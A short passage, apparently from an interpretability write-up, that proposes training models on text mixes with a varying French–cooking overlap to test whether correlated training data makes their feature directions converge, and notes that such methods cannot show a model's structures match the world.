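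Researchers could train several models on different mixes of text. In each mix, half the texts would be French and half would be about cooking, but the share that are both would vary from 25% to 45%. The two properties are independent at 25%, while at 45%, nine in ten French texts are about cooking, compared with one in ten of the others. If the overlap between $w_1$ and $w_2$, measured on balanced texts, grows with this share across repeated runs, the correlation in the training text caused the increase. Steering each model along $w_1$ would then show whether the overlap also affects its output.

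None of these methods can show that a structure in a model matches the world. A model might merge French with cooking because the two often appear together in its training text, regardless of what French speakers actually write about.
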